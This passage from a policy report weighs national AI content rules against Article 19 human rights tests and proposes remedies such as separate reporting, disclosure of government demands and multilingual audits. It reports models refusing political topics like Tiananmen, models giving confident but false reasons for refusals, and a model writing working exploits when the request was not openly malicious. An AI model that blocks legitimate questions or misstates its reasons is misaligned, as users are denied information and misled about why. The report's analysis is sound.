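The fourth question is whether the rule meets the human rights standard in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. The article protects the right to seek, receive and share information. It allows governments to limit that right, but a limit has to satisfy four conditions:

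- **Legality:** a law sets the limit, clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim:** the limit protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity:** the limit addresses a real threat, and a milder measure wouldn't do.
- **Proportionality:** the harm to free expression isn't excessive compared with the benefit.

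The treaty binds governments that have ratified it, including Russia, India and the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Companies aren't parties to the treaty, but the Oversight Board also relies on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. Under these principles, a company should look for ways to respect international rights when local law conflicts with them. The company is also responsible for addressing harm linked to its business relationships, which for a model developer could include harm from its customers' products.

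Here is how one clause from each country does on the four tests:

| Clause | Identifiable victim? | Same if countries are swapped? | Disclosed to users? | Article 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: answers may not harm the national image | No | No | The rule is public, but a refusal needn't mention it | Fails: vague, and a state's image is not a listed aim |
| Russia: sovereign and national models must comply with traditional values | None specified | No | The values are public; the checking rules were still in draft in November | Doubtful: too vague so far, though developers can decline the status |
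| India: maps must match the official one | No proof of harm needed | No | The law and map are public, but a viewer may not learn of the dispute | Clear, with a possible security aim, but prison seems disproportionate |
| United States: undisclosed ideological steering is deceptive (FTC proposal) | Yes, misled consumers | Names no country, but its examples target one side of American politics | Disclosure is the purpose | Disputed: a legitimate aim, but "ideological" is vague |

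A government could contest these judgements. Russia might argue that traditional values come under "morals", which the treaty does list. But the UN committee that interprets the treaty says that limits on moral grounds can't rest on a single tradition, and Russia's decree is explicitly about Russian values. India could argue that a wrong map encourages China or Pakistan to press its claims, but it would have to explain why a correction or a label wouldn't be enough.

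The tests work better on individual answers than on whole categories. China's separatism category covers both a call to bomb a police station in Xinjiang, which has obvious victims, and the statement that Taiwan is a country, which doesn't. A government that only wanted to prevent violence could define the category more narrowly.

### Separate reporting

The easiest remedy is to report political and harm-related results separately. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how a combined score can hide differences, even when politics isn't involved. According to CAISI, the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused to develop working exploits when the request wasn't openly malicious. Averaging these results would have made the model look moderately cautious in both cases.

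Somebody would have to decide which results are political. Ethnic hatred, terrorism and false information could be classed as political or not, and a government might classify peaceful activism as extremism. It would be simpler for providers to publish a result for each of China's 31 risks and let readers group them. Providers already need criteria for recognising each risk, so this would add only modest work.

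But they would need larger samples. With the smallest permitted question bank, a random sample of 1,000 might include only about 25 questions on the national image, so one bad answer would change the result for those questions by four percentage points.

Chinese regulators have little reason to ask for such a breakdown. Foreign evaluators could produce their own, as CAISI did when it reported a separate figure for Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers. CAISI's later reports omit political tests, which avoids mixing them with security but leaves buyers without information about a model's politics.

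### Disclosing government demands

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests and publish how they respond when a request conflicts with human rights law. Disclosure has a precedent in social media. Following the Board's advice, Meta started telling users in 2024 why it had removed their posts, including when a government had requested the removal.

A removed post usually has one identifiable reason, while a model's answer may reflect thousands of training choices. A company can also change its model to avoid trouble before any official contacts it. Disclosure would then show no government requests, and users might wrongly conclude that governments had no influence.

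It wouldn't reveal the effect of state media either. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes Waight and colleagues' warning that a model "severs information and opinion from their source". A government whose wording is already in the training data doesn't have to ask a company for anything. A list of data sources would help only a little, because most of the matching text the researchers found wasn't on known government or news sites.

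Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation prefer requiring companies to disclose facts, such as their training sources and system prompts. A system prompt already exists in writing, so publishing it doesn't force a company to describe its own ideology. The executive order on "woke AI" already lets federal vendors meet its requirements partly through such disclosure. The groups also cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some transparency about system prompts.

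Publishing system prompts would expose an instruction to favour one party or to describe Taiwan as a Chinese province, but not a preference that the model learned in post-training. For example, DeepSeek could publish an empty system prompt, and its model would still refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

### Refusals that give a reason

The Oversight Board wants notices that name the law behind a refusal. China's standard doesn't require this, but it does require providers to explain the limitations of their service somewhere easy to find. A notice about political restrictions could go there if the government allowed it.

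The Board's study showed that the reasons a model gives are unreliable, so companies can't leave the explanation to the model. A confident but false reason could mislead users more than a plain "I can't help with that".

When a separate filter blocks an answer, the company can give a reliable notice of the reason because it can record which rule the filter applied. This is much harder when the refusal comes from training, because the developer may not know the cause. In that case, an honest notice could say only that the model declined to answer and that the company knows of no law requiring the refusal.

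Even perfect notices would cover only part of the problem, because they apply when a chatbot visibly withholds something, and an answer that follows the state's position looks complete. If companies had to explain every refusal, some might train their models to give the official position instead, as China's limit on refusals already encourages them to do.

### Audits in several languages

An audit in one language can be very misleading. A buyer who read only CAISI's English result for Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, would underestimate the problem for Chinese-speaking customers. The Oversight Board's study has the same limitation because all its requests were in English.

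Chinese companies should already have test questions in every language their services support, but those questions check whether a model follows the state's restrictions. An independent auditor would need to ask similar questions and score the answers differently.

The auditor also needs a standard for correct answers that isn't set by one government. Just Security recommends joint assessments by the United States and its partners, building on a network of ten governments that already share evaluation methods. It suggests adding others, such as India and Taiwan, and estimates that CAISI would need $60 million a year for regular testing and its other work. Joint testing would reduce the influence of any one government, but these governments share many views on China, and India and Taiwan have their own territorial claims.

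In response to Hartford's complaint, auditors could improve the design by testing every model on the official narratives of several governments, including their own, and publishing the results by country and language. A buyer in Jakarta could then see whether a model repeats the US government's talking points as readily as the Chinese government's.
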